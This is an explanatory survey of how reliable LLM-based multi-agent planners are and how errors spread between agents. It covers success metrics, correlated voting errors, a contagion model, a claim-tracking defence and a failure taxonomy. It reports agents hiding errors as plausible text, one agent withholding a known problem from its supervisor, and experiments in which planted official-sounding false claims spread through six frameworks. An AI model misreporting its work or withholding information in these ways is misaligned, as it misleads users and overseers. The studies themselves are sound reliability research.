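# Reliability of LLM-based multi-agent planners in high-stakes tasks, and how errors spread between agents

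## What a multi-agent planner is and how its reliability is measured

A multi-agent planner is a group of AI programs that turn a request into a plan and carry out some or all of it. Each program runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue a given text. Companies and researchers build these planners for software work, financial analysis, customer service and travel booking. Typically, one program looks up information, another summarizes it and a third acts on the summary. Each works mostly from what the others pass on, so one program's mistake can spread to the whole group.

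### Agents, tools and orchestrators

An agent is a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop. At each step, the model receives its context, which contains its instructions and everything that has happened so far, and outputs an action. Most actions are tool calls, which are short structured texts that name a function and fill in its parameters, such as a flight search with a city and a date. The model itself only returns text, so the program executes the function and adds the result to the context for the next step.

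*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines the loop formally. At step t, the agent's decision function π maps its history h to an action, α = π(h). The environment returns an observation o, and the pair (α, o) is added to the history. Nothing in this loop marks an observation as true or false, so a false price enters the history just as a correct one does, and later actions build on it.

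Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that some of its customers reserve "agent" for systems that work on their own for long periods, while others include programs that follow a fixed sequence of steps. The part that matters for reliability is the loop in which a system uses each result to choose its next step, because a wrong result can influence the next choice.

An orchestrator is the agent that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. A trace is the full record of one run, including its messages, tool calls and results.

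Suppose a traveller asks for a return flight from Lisbon to Oslo and three hotel nights, for at most €1,200, with free cancellation. A search agent queries airline and hotel sites and gets back forty listings with prices, terms and guest reviews. A summarising agent cuts them to a shortlist of three. A booking agent picks one, fills in the names and dates, and pays with the traveller's card.

Outside data enters through the search agent, whose tool results contain text from hotels, reviewers and possibly scammers. It can also enter when the booking agent opens a seller's page or reads a message from a host. Money leaves only through the booking agent's payment call. If the summary omits the word "non-refundable", the booking agent pays for a room that breaks the traveller's condition, even though nothing in its input looked wrong. This is error propagation, in which one agent uses another's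 wrong output as a premise.

The distinction between looking and committing also applies to the tools in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a well-known test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. Six of the airline tools change the database, for example by booking or cancelling a flight, and seven leave it unchanged.

### Why builders divide the work, and how they connect the parts

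Several search agents can query ten sites at once, while a single agent would query them in turn. Specialised roles also make it easier to restrict access, since only the booking agent needs the payment card. Forty listings with all their reviews may not fit into one context window, the amount of text a model can read at one time, but they can be divided among several agents. A second agent can also check the first agent's work.

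Anthropic's research product uses a lead agent with parallel subagents. The company recommends this design for heavily parallel work and for material too large for one context window, but advises against it when the parts of a task depend closely on one another. Planning a trip involves both parallel and dependent work, since flight searches can run at the same time but the hotel dates depend on the flight.

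A single agent keeps every step in one history, whereas a team has to compress what it knows into messages. Kim and colleagues call the resulting loss of information a coordination tax. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a stage with no new evidence only reprocesses what the other stages already had. A checker that reads only the shortlist can therefore notice a total above €1,200, but not that the hotel does not exist.

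The topology of a planner is the pattern of who receives whose messages. The trip as described is a chain, in which each agent hears only from the one before it. Other arrangements suit the same task:

- **Independent agents with an aggregator.** Three search agents work on separate sites without seeing one another's results, and an aggregator joins their lists. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, the aggregator does not compare the lists at all.
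- **Hierarchy.** An orchestrator hands out the parts, reads every result and can send work back. The workers do not talk among themselves.
- **Peer-to-peer.** Every agent writes to every other, usually in rounds, until they agree. Five agents have 20 one-way links between them, against five links from an orchestrator to five workers.
- **Planner with executors.** One agent writes the list of steps in advance and others carry them out. A wrong assumption in the plan reaches every executor whose step depends on it, unless the design allows for revision.

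Real systems mix these topologies. Pan and colleagues expect a chain to lose evidence through repeated summarising, a central coordinator to become a single point of failure, and a dense peer network to reinforce false consensus, meaning stable agreement on a wrong claim. These expectations come from a perspective article and still need to be tested.

### High stakes and justified trust

Whether a task is high-stakes depends on how much harm a mistake does, whether anyone can undo it, and how soon somebody notices it, and these factors interact. Booking a hotel room for the wrong week, with free cancellation, costs the traveller nothing if he notices the error in the confirmation that evening, but he pays for the whole stay if he finds out at the reception desk. A bank transfer to a fraudulent landlord is large and practically irreversible, and the traveller tends to discover the fraud on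 arrival.

A system may also detect a fault without repairing it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces faults through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using AI tools for the annotation. An agent or check detected the fault in a third of these runs, but detection never led to a response that removed the faulty state. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it cannot show how often detection prevents a run from failing.

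Trusting a planner means relying on it with justification, for a stated task under stated conditions. Pan and colleagues require any reliability claim to define failure, describe the operating conditions, and include evidence gathered under those conditions. "It books trips well" is too vague to meet that standard, but "It books refundable trips under €1,200 on these four sites, and pays for a wrong one less than once in a thousand" could meet it if tests supported it. The evidence also goes out of date when the system changes. Anyone who replaces the model behind the summarising agent, for example, must test the affected parts again.

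How reliable a planner needs to be depends on whether a person checks its work. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe that people may accept unpredictable failures on one task in ten from an assistant, but not from a system that works on its own. For example, a trip planner may be reliable enough to draft an itinerary for someone to review, but not to pay for the trip without that review.

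### Success, once and repeatedly

The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of runs that end correctly. A task such as planning a trip takes many steps, so even small error rates per step lower the success rate. The measure also depends on how accurate the grader is. Yao and colleagues compare the database at the end of a run with the one correct final state. This is fast and objective, but they concede that a run can pass even if the agent acted without the customer's required confirmation. Answer keys also contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues use only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks in that test because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

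Repeated attempts at the same tasks provide very little information about how a planner will perform on new ones. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulate 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. The standard error of the average is 0.073 if the calculation accounts for the grouping of attempts by task. It is 0.025, almost three times too small, if the calculation treats the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks.

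Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for tasks that must come out right every time. It is the probability that all k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. By contrast, pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. That measure suits programming, where tests can pick out the good attempt, but not travel booking, where the traveller has to pay for every attempt. For a task with success probability p, pass^k equals p to the power k. A planner that gets a given trip right nine times in ten has pass^8 = 0.9⁸, about 0.43, so it is more likely than not to get at least one of eight attempts wrong.

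That figure assumes independent runs. If a fraudulent hotel sits at the top of the search results all week, the eight runs may well fail together. Each task's own success rate must also be raised to the power k before averaging, as Milletarì and Kundu stress. Two planners can both average 90% and still differ in pass^8. A planner with a 90% chance of success on every trip has a pass^8 of 0.43. If the other always succeeds on nine trips out of ten and always fails on the tenth, its pass^8 is 0.90, and its owner can learn which trips not to give it.

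In the first results with this measure, from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks in a single run and on under 25% in all eight runs. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight runs on only about 2% of them, so its chance of success must have differed widely from task to task. An agent that always succeeded on a quarter of the tasks and about half the time on the rest would produce roughly the same results.

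Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from c successes in n runs by dividing the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all n. For 18 successes in 20 runs, this gives a pass^8 of 0.35. Raising 18/20 to the eighth power gives 0.43. This simpler method overestimates pass^k on average, which matters most when there are few runs.

Newer models still solve a task on some attempts and fail it on others. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times per task on the airline tasks and on a test of general assistance. They score consistency as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task the agent always or never solves scores 1, and a task it solves half the time scores 0. Consistency was modest throughout, and overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of model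 releases. The study tested single agents, and a team may do better or worse than its members.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. This breakdown is often more useful to an agent's owner than any average, especially after an upgrade. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after additional training on 104 booking tasks. The mean success rate rose from 53% to 63%. The observed rate rose on 62 tasks and fell on 24, and 35 of these 86 changes were statistically significant at the 95% level.

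### Failures without a signal

A silent failure is a run that ends wrongly without any error signal. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes such runs as leaving the task incomplete with no exception, error code or unusual delay. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) notes that errors in ordinary networked software, by contrast, usually come with a code. The airline tools in τ-bench allow both signalled and silent errors. They return an error message if a payment method is missing from the customer's profile, but they don't check the number of bags the customer must pay for, which the agent has to work out itself.

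Language models can fail in a way that older software doesn't, by turning an error into fluent, plausible text for the user. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in one personal assistant in daily use, and Wu considers this the most dangerous class among them. In travel planning, a search might time out and the summary might then state that no cheaper flights exist. Wu is an independent researcher who studied a single system, so his paper shows that this happens but not how often.

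Published rates of silent failure depend on the denominator. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that about 75% of all failures are silent. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 confirmed cases in 1,030 runs on security-related programming tasks, or about 17% of runs. These figures do not conflict, because the first is a share of failures and the second is a share of runs. If 100 trips in 1,000 go wrong, 75 of them silently, the silent-failure rate is 75% of failures but 7.5% of runs. For a traveller who has received a confirmation, the relevant rate is 7.7%, the share of the 975 trips that look finished but are wrong.

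### Deception and false alarms

None of these measures covers deliberate attacks. Rabanser and colleagues exclude them and test only natural variation and accidental faults, but a planner that is consistent on honest listings can still accept every fraudulent one. Resistance to deception therefore needs its own measure, the share of fraudulent offers that the planner rejects. A planner that refuses every booking would get a perfect score, so this measure must be reported with the false-alarm rate, the share of honest offers that the planner rejects. A later test with fraudulent listings uses its own versions of both.

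The balance depends on how common fraud is. Suppose 20 listings in 1,000 are fraudulent, and a planner flags 90% of those and 5% of the legitimate ones. It gives 67 warnings, of which 18 are correct. A traveller who sees nearly three false warnings for every correct one may soon stop reading them.

### Expected loss

Expected loss adds up the possible outcomes of a run, each weighted by its probability and its cost. Unlike the success rate, it distinguishes a planner that gives up from a planner that pays the wrong person. With invented numbers for 1,000 trips:

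| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct bookings | 950 | 900 |
| Stops and reports that it could not book (€10 of the traveller's time each) | 30 | 98 |
| Wrong payments that nobody can recover (€1,500 each) | 20 | 2 |
| Total loss | €30,300 | €3,980 |
| Expected loss per trip | €30.30 | €3.98 |

Planner A has a higher success rate than Planner B, 95% against 90%, but more than seven times the expected loss. Planner A would be the better choice only if a wrong payment cost less than about €38, or if each additional completed booking were worth more than about €526 to the traveller. It may well be the better choice for booking a restaurant table with a small deposit.

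Rabanser and colleagues use the same logic but measure severity instead of money. They multiply the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breach, scoring low-severity breaches 0.25, medium ones 0.5 and high ones 1. They keep the result out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide catastrophic harm in 1% of cases when the agent behaves well in the other 99%. Expected loss has a milder form of the same defect, because it is the same for a €4,000 loss once in a thousand trips as for a €4 loss on every trip, though most travellers would not consider the two equal.

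The rare, costly outcomes are also the hardest to measure. Planner B makes an unrecoverable payment twice in 1,000 trips, so a tester would need about 1,500 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Running the 26 usable airline tasks five times each gives 130 runs, and a tester would see no unrecoverable payments in a test of that size about three times in four.

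## Mathematical models of how errors spread between agents

If a planner's steps fail independently and each has a known error rate, simple arithmetic gives the planner's overall error rate. But language models often fail together, which matters most when they are used to check one another. Agents that read one another's messages require another kind of mathematical model, which researchers have adapted from the study of epidemics.

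### Errors along a chain

Suppose booking a trip takes five steps: search, summary, choice of hotel, entry of names and dates, and payment. If each step independently succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Long chains can fail often even when each step is much more accurate. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate that with 99% accuracy per step, a ten-step chain succeeds 90.4% of the time and a hundred-step chain 36.6%.

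A checker after each step helps a great deal. If it catches and repairs 80% of errors, the error rate per step falls from 10% to 2%, and the success rate for the trip rises to 0.98⁵, or about 90%. This assumes the checker never spoils a correct result. If it spoils 2% of them, each step succeeds 96.2% of the time and the trip only 82%.

The 59% figure assumes that the steps fail independently, that no later step repairs an earlier mistake, and that every step is necessary. Without independence, the success rate can differ even if each of the five agents still errs on 10% of trips. If all five misread the same ambiguous request on those trips and make no other mistakes, they fail together and the planner succeeds 90% of the time. If no trip contains more than one mistake, each agent fails on a different 10% of trips, so only 50% succeed.

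Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the exact chance that they all succeed if each rate is the chance that a step succeeds after all the earlier steps in the same run have succeeded. A booking agent may do better in a separate test with short, tidy inputs than at the end of a long run, and multiplying such test results would overestimate the chance that the whole run succeeds.

A plan can still succeed after an error if a later agent corrects it or if the failed step was unnecessary. A booking agent that opens the hotel's own page may notice that the room is non-refundable and send the shortlist back, and a wrong summary of the breakfast reviews may change nothing. So 59% is a reasonable first guess for a chain without checks, but the true figure could be higher or lower.

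### Voting and shared causes

A builder can also give the same question to several agents and take the majority answer. Suppose three agents judge whether a listing is genuine and each is wrong 10% of the time. If they err independently, the majority answer is wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

Now suppose that in 5% of cases something misleads all three agents, such as a convincing set of forged reviews. Each agent's overall error rate stays at 10% if it is wrong in about 5.3% of the other cases. The majority is then wrong in the 5% of cases with a shared cause and in 0.8% of the rest, or about 5.8% in total. The error rate of the vote has doubled, although no agent has become less accurate. Using nine agents would reduce it to 5.0%, but adding more could not reduce it below 5%.

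A builder might require all three agents to approve a payment, because a wrong payment costs more than a missed booking. If each agent wrongly approves 10% of fraudulent listings, three independent agents together approve 0.1% of them. With the shared cause, they approve 5.0%, fifty times as many, and requiring unanimous approval is only slightly safer than requiring a majority.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove that shared errors weaken unanimity rules in this way. They also used votes from 28 language models to test how many approvals a committee should require. Expected loss was 15.7% lower than with majority voting when they chose the number based on how serious wrong approvals and wrong rejections were, and allowed for shared errors. About four fifths of that reduction came from considering the seriousness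 of each kind of error, and one fifth from modelling the shared errors. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, also allows for correlated errors in a bound for designs with redundant checks.

### The Six Sigma Agent

Patel and colleagues propose using voting to meet the Six Sigma manufacturing standard, which permits 3.4 defects per million opportunities. Their system splits a task into small actions and has five language-model calls attempt each one. Software groups the answers by meaning and picks the largest group. If that group holds less than 60% of the votes, the system adds four attempts at a time, up to thirteen in total. For models that are wrong 5% of the time, they report 1,100 defects per million with five votes and 3.4 with up to thirteen. They describe the second rate as a 14,700-fold improvement over a single agent.

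Patel and colleagues calculate these defect rates in an appendix, using the binomial formula, which assumes independent votes. They describe three business uses, with invoices, support tickets and contracts, but do not say how many actions they checked. To support a rate of 3.4 per million by observation, at 95% confidence, they would have needed to check about 880,000 actions and find no defects.

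The calculation has gaps even if the votes are independent. For thirteen votes the formula gives about 1.0 defects per million, so the reported 3.4 is the target rather than the result. The system also rarely collects thirteen votes, since the first five settle about 89% of actions. Four or five wrong votes out of five pass the 60% threshold at once if they agree on the same answer. Independent voters with a 5% error rate cast that many wrong votes about 30 times per million, nearly nine times the target. (In one of the worked examples the system does ask for more votes after a 4–1 split, which the published rule would not do.)

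Shared errors make a much larger difference. In the equation that Patel and colleagues use for them, all agents share one outcome with probability ρ, right or wrong, and vote independently otherwise. The error rate of the vote is then

(1 − ρ) × P + ρ × p,

where p is the error rate of one agent and P is the error rate of an independent vote. They report a ρ of 0.08 for models from different families. With p at 5%, the second term alone comes to 0.4%, or 4,000 defects per million, which is more than a thousand times the target.

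They nevertheless conclude that the system can tolerate a correlation of 0.99. This is an algebra error, because their formula for the tolerance gives one minus the tolerance. Solving their equation correctly for thirteen votes gives a maximum correlation of about 0.00005.

Voting still helps considerably under these assumptions. One of the paper's invoice tasks has eight actions. A single agent with a 5% error rate per action would make at least one mistake on 34% of such invoices. Voting with ρ at 0.08 would cut that roughly tenfold, to about 3%, which is still far short of the Six Sigma standard.

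### How often language models make the same mistakes

Other measurements of the correlation are well above 0.08. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models decided whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority label counted as correct.

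The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.39, measured on the same scale as the 0.08. By a standard formula, k voters with this correlation are worth k / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.39) independent votes. Nine models are worth about 2.2 votes, and adding more models could not raise this above about 2.6. With a correlation of 0.39, the equation for the Six Sigma Agent gives an error rate of 2% per action, which means a mistake on about 15% of the eight-action invoices.

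All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The models gave the same verdict on 319 pairs, and 29 of these verdicts were wrong, so unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. The agents reached this false consensus without communicating. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs and the best single model on 71.8%, so the other eight models added almost nothing to accuracy.

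Kohli chose a third of the pairs from those on which the human annotators disagreed most, so some of the answers counted as errors are defensible readings. The correlation may well be lower for plain facts such as a price. But the difficulty of the items accounted for only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, or 14% when Kohli sorted the items into finer groups.

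Asking one model several times helps even less. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes on four approve-or-reject tasks covering factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. They assume that each vote depends on a hidden score and estimate how strongly two voters' hidden scores correlate. The median correlation was 1.00 for repeated runs of the same model, and the average was about 0.6 for freely downloadable models from different families. These figures are not comparable with 0.39 or 0.08, because the correlation between hidden scores is higher than the correlation between the votes themselves when marked right or wrong.

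They also derive the error rate that remains with an unlimited number of voters. If every voter has accuracy a and every pair has latent correlation ρ, the majority is wrong with probability Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an accuracy of 90% and a correlation of 0.6, this is 4.9%, about half the 10% error rate of a single voter.

When a question has more than two possible answers, scattered errors rarely win a vote, so it matters how often models give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of multiple-choice questions, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more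 accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

*Kim, Garg and colleagues* also used models to grade one another. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers it would have given itself. Shared errors also weaken the checker in the five-step chain. Suppose the checker misses half of each step's errors because it would make them too, and catches 80% of the rest. It then catches 40% of all errors, and the trip succeeds 73% of the time, compared with 90% if it caught 80% of all errors.

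The newest measurement, from September 2026, is in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026), which compared 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of test questions. Tieman and Markou measured how similarly two models write by compressing their answers to unrelated prompts together, since texts that share patterns compress to a smaller size. They also measured how often the two models gave the same wrong answer, on a scale where 0 means no more often than chance and 1 is the maximum. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the least similar 0.086.

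A builder could use this method to choose models for a panel, although even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than chance would produce. Similarity in meaning did not predict the score, which was about 0.14 both for the pairs whose answers were closest in meaning and for those whose answers were furthest apart. Tieman and Markou tested only pairs and did not test whether a team of dissimilar models makes better decisions.

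*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 tested models answered incorrectly. On one of these questions, all the models chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six others, 36 of the 37 did.

None of these studies included a deliberately deceptive source. If three search agents read the same fake listing, they have another reason to make the same mistake, even if different companies built them.

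### A contagion model

In many planners, agents read one another's messages before answering, although voting assumes that they answer independently. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a contagion model to describe how errors then spread.

Xie and colleagues follow a single false claim through a group of agents. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it. The probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t is sᵢ(t), and the average of this probability over all agents is the coverage, S(t). They call it false consensus when coverage stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds.

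The propagation rate β is the probability that an agent with the false claim passes it on to one reader in one round. Agent j therefore passes it to agent i with probability β·sⱼ(t) and fails to do so with probability 1 − β·sⱼ(t). If these attempts are independent, the probability that all of them fail is the product of the separate probabilities of failure. The probability that at least one succeeds is

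fᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β·sⱼ(t)),

where the product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads.

The decay rate δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim during a round, whether it forgets the claim, corrects itself or learns better from a check. The adoption probability for the next round is then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)·sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·fᵢ(t).

The first part covers agents that already had the claim and kept it, and the second covers agents that have just picked it up.

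If four agents all read one another, with β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, and only one starts with the claim, coverage starts at 0.25. After one round, the first agent still has the claim with probability 1 − δ = 0.975, and each of the others has it with probability β = 0.37. Coverage is then (0.975 + 3 × 0.37)/4, or about 0.52.

In the second round, each of the other three agents receives messages from the first agent and from two others that may have adopted the claim. The probability that all three sources fail to pass on the claim is (1 − 0.37 × 0.975) × (1 − 0.37 × 0.37)², or 0.476, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.524. Each of these agents then has an adoption probability of 0.975 × 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.524, or 0.69. The first agent's adoption probability is 0.96, and coverage reaches about 0.76.

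A simpler condition shows whether a rare error will grow at all. While all adoption probabilities are small, fᵢ(t) is close to β times the sum of the sⱼ(t), and 1 − sᵢ(t) is close to 1. The equations for all agents then combine into

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA]·s(t),

where s(t) lists the adoption probabilities, I is the identity matrix, and A is a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. Repeated multiplication by this matrix eventually changes coverage by a factor of 1 − δ + βλ per round. Here λ is the spectral radius of A, its largest eigenvalue in absolute terms. Coverage grows if this factor exceeds 1, which means that βλ must exceed δ. Four fully connected agents have a λ of 3, so βλ is 1.11, far above the decay rate of 0.025.

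### How well the model fits

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ by having five agents exchange messages for five rounds, with 20 trials for each topology. The "error" was a meaningless random codeword, and an agent counted as infected if its output contained the exact codeword. The table gives their estimates, along with values of λ calculated from the connections they describe.

| Topology | β | δ | Final coverage | λ | βλ |
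|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, with two-way links to a central agent | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.34 |
| One-way chain ("layered") | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain with some two-way links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 0.82 | varies with the links | varies |
| Fully connected | 0.37 | 0.025 | 0.98 | 4 | 1.48 |

The results for the one-way chain contradict the growth condition. No message returns to an agent that sent it, so the chain's spectral radius is zero. That makes βλ zero, and the condition therefore predicts no growth, but the codeword reached 92% coverage. Xie and colleagues report the condition and the chain's results but do not discuss the conflict.

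The full equation does predict spread along a chain. If the first of five agents has the codeword, the fitted values give coverage that rises from 0.20 to 0.38, 0.57, 0.75 and 0.93 over four rounds. The growth condition misses this spread because the spectral radius describes long-run growth, which requires loops. An error can cause harm by passing down a chain just once, as in a travel planner where the last agent makes the payment. Builders of chains should therefore use the full equation instead of the growth condition.

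For the other topologies the condition is too easy to meet. With δ at 0.025, five fully connected agents meet it whenever β exceeds about 0.006. Xie and colleagues also define a risk ratio, βλ/δ, which is unstable when δ is small. For the fully connected group the ratio is about 59, but it would be 296 if δ were 0.005, and for the star it is undefined because δ is zero. They acknowledge this, recommend the inequality when δ is small or zero, and describe the ratio as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

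The close fit of the curves is only modest evidence for the model, because Xie and colleagues fitted two parameters to four data points for each topology and took the starting level from the data. They also started every agent at the same level, although in the experiment one agent had the codeword first. In the example with four agents, starting each at 0.25 lowers coverage after one round from 0.52 to 0.43.

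According to Xie and colleagues, β represents how susceptible the agents are, while A represents how their connections expose them. If so, β should stay roughly constant when only the connections change, but their estimates range from 0.37 to 0.92. In further runs with realistic false claims, β was 0.22 for one star-shaped system and 0.47 for another. Builders therefore have to measure β in their own system because they cannot look it up by topology.

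The model also assumes that agents adopt a claim independently, which is doubtful when they share a language model. A coverage of 0.5 could mean that half the agents adopt the claim in every run, or that all of them adopt it in half of the runs. A majority vote might help in the first case but would be useless in the second. A fraudulent listing that every agent reads can also produce high coverage before any agent has sent a message.

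### Three weaknesses in working systems

Xie and colleagues then planted a more realistic error in six widely used frameworks for building multi-agent systems. The instructions for the agent that starts the work included a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% did. Several of these teams included a reviewer, but it did not reliably stop the error. The researchers call this weakness cascade amplification.

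They also found that the position of the error matters. In two frameworks with an orchestrator, an error in the orchestrator reached all the agents, while an error in a worker reached only 9.7% of them in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. An orchestrator can thus limit the spread of a worker's error.

The third weakness, consensus inertia, is that an error becomes harder to correct as more later work depends on it. When a correction came at step 2, the team had produced 1.0 rounds of contaminated work on average, compared with 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. This evidence is weak because the measure counts the faulty work done before the correction, which is bound to rise with delay, and does not show whether late corrections fail more often.

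Because the researchers planted all of these errors, the results measure how far an error spreads once it exists, but not how often one arises. An error planted in an agent's instructions is also unusually likely to spread, because agents are supposed to follow their instructions. When the researchers sent a plainly worded false claim as an ordinary message, it seldom affected the final result. The main exception was one framework on mathematical tasks, where it affected the result in 46.7% of runs. When they made the claim look official or urgent, it affected between 77% and 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks. Agents evidently reject many false claims, but they can be far too trusting of claims that sound authoritative.

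### Tracking claims between agents

As a defence, Xie and colleagues built a program that intercepts every message between agents without changing the topology. It splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record pass through. If a claim contradicts the record, the program returns the message to its sender for correction, along with the conflicting evidence.

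A claim is uncertain if the record neither supports nor contradicts it. The fastest setting forwards uncertain claims with a warning label and keeps them out of the confirmed record. The middle setting checks only those from influential agents, such as summarisers, against outside evidence, and the strictest checks them all.

The tests covered three frameworks and compared the program with agents that simply reviewed their own messages before sending them:

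| Method | False claim kept out of the final result | Usable result without the false claim | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Claim tracking, fastest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim tracking, middle setting | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim tracking, strictest setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

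Xie and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the program prevented final infection in at least 89% of runs, but that figure is an average over frameworks and types of message. In the worst combination, LangGraph with the fastest setting and official-sounding claims, the program kept the false claim out of the results only 58.3% of the time.

Two other defences in the comparison kept the false claim out of 79% and 76% of results, but mostly by preventing the agents from completing their work. Only 11% and 16% of runs, respectively, produced a usable result.

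The program worked because it blocked messages. When it could detect false claims but not send them back, it kept them out of 3.1% of results, compared with 2.2% without any defence. Detection alone did not remove the fault, as in the failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. In the contagion model, the defence lowers β. In LangGraph, the fastest setting reduced the estimated β from 0.42 to 0.07, and final coverage fell from 0.80 to 0.18.

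The outside evidence in these tests came from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and from a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves. A travel planner has no such knowledge base to check whether a flat in Oslo exists or whether its reviews are genuine. If it has to rely on the booking platform for that evidence, and the listing or reviews there are fraudulent, the program may confirm the false claim and pass it on as trusted.

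## What the records of failed runs show

The models of voting and contagion assume an error has occurred and calculate what happens to it. To learn which errors occur in practice, researchers read the traces of failed runs and label what went wrong. This is slow because an average trace can exceed 15,000 lines, so language models now do much of the labelling.

### The MAST taxonomy

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) compiled the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), the list of failures that later studies usually compare their own with. Annotators read 150 traces from five systems, described each problem in their own words without fixed categories, and then merged the descriptions into 14 failure modes.

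Three annotators then labelled the same traces separately to test whether the definitions were clear. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.24 on the first five traces and reached 0.88 after they rewrote, split and merged definitions. Outsiders with only the written definitions would probably agree less, because these annotators had argued over the wording themselves.

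OpenAI's o1 model, whose labels agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.77, made it possible to label far more traces. The full dataset has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, which write software, solve math problems, operate apps or answer questions from the web. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3, Qwen and CodeLlama.

The table compares the April 2025 version, based on just over 200 traces, with the October 2025 version, based on the full dataset. The percentages are shares of all labelled failures, and one run can contain several.

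| Group | Failure mode | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeys the task's requirements | 11.0% | 11.8% |
| | Disobeys its assigned role | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| | Repeats finished steps | 17.1% | 15.7% |
| | Loses earlier conversation | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| | Does not recognise when to stop | 9.8% | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarts the conversation | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| | Does not ask for clarification | 11.7% | 6.8% |
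| | Drifts away from the task | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| | Withholds information | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| | Acts against its own reasoning | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Stops too early | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| | Checks nothing or only part | 6.8% | 8.2% |
| | Checks incorrectly | 6.7% | 9.1% |

Repeated steps and actions that contradict the agent's reasoning are the most common failures in both lists. The shares of other failures are less stable, and the share for failing to ask for clarification fell from 11.7% to 6.8% when the sample grew. Small differences between failure modes are therefore weak evidence of which is more common.

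### Three failures in their traces

In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one app. In one trace, the supervisor told the phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent read in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it used the email address anyway and did not tell the supervisor about the mismatch. The login failed, the supervisor did not ask why, and after several more exchanges it marked the task as failed. Cemri and colleagues conclude that the phone agent withheld information and the supervisor failed to ask for clarification.

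ChatDev imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as programmer and reviewer. When the researchers asked it for a version of the word game Wordle with a new word every day, it wrote a program with a small fixed list of words. They suspected that the request was ambiguous, so they asked again and explicitly ruled out a fixed list. ChatDev still used one, which counts as disobeying the task's requirements, and it also introduced new errors.

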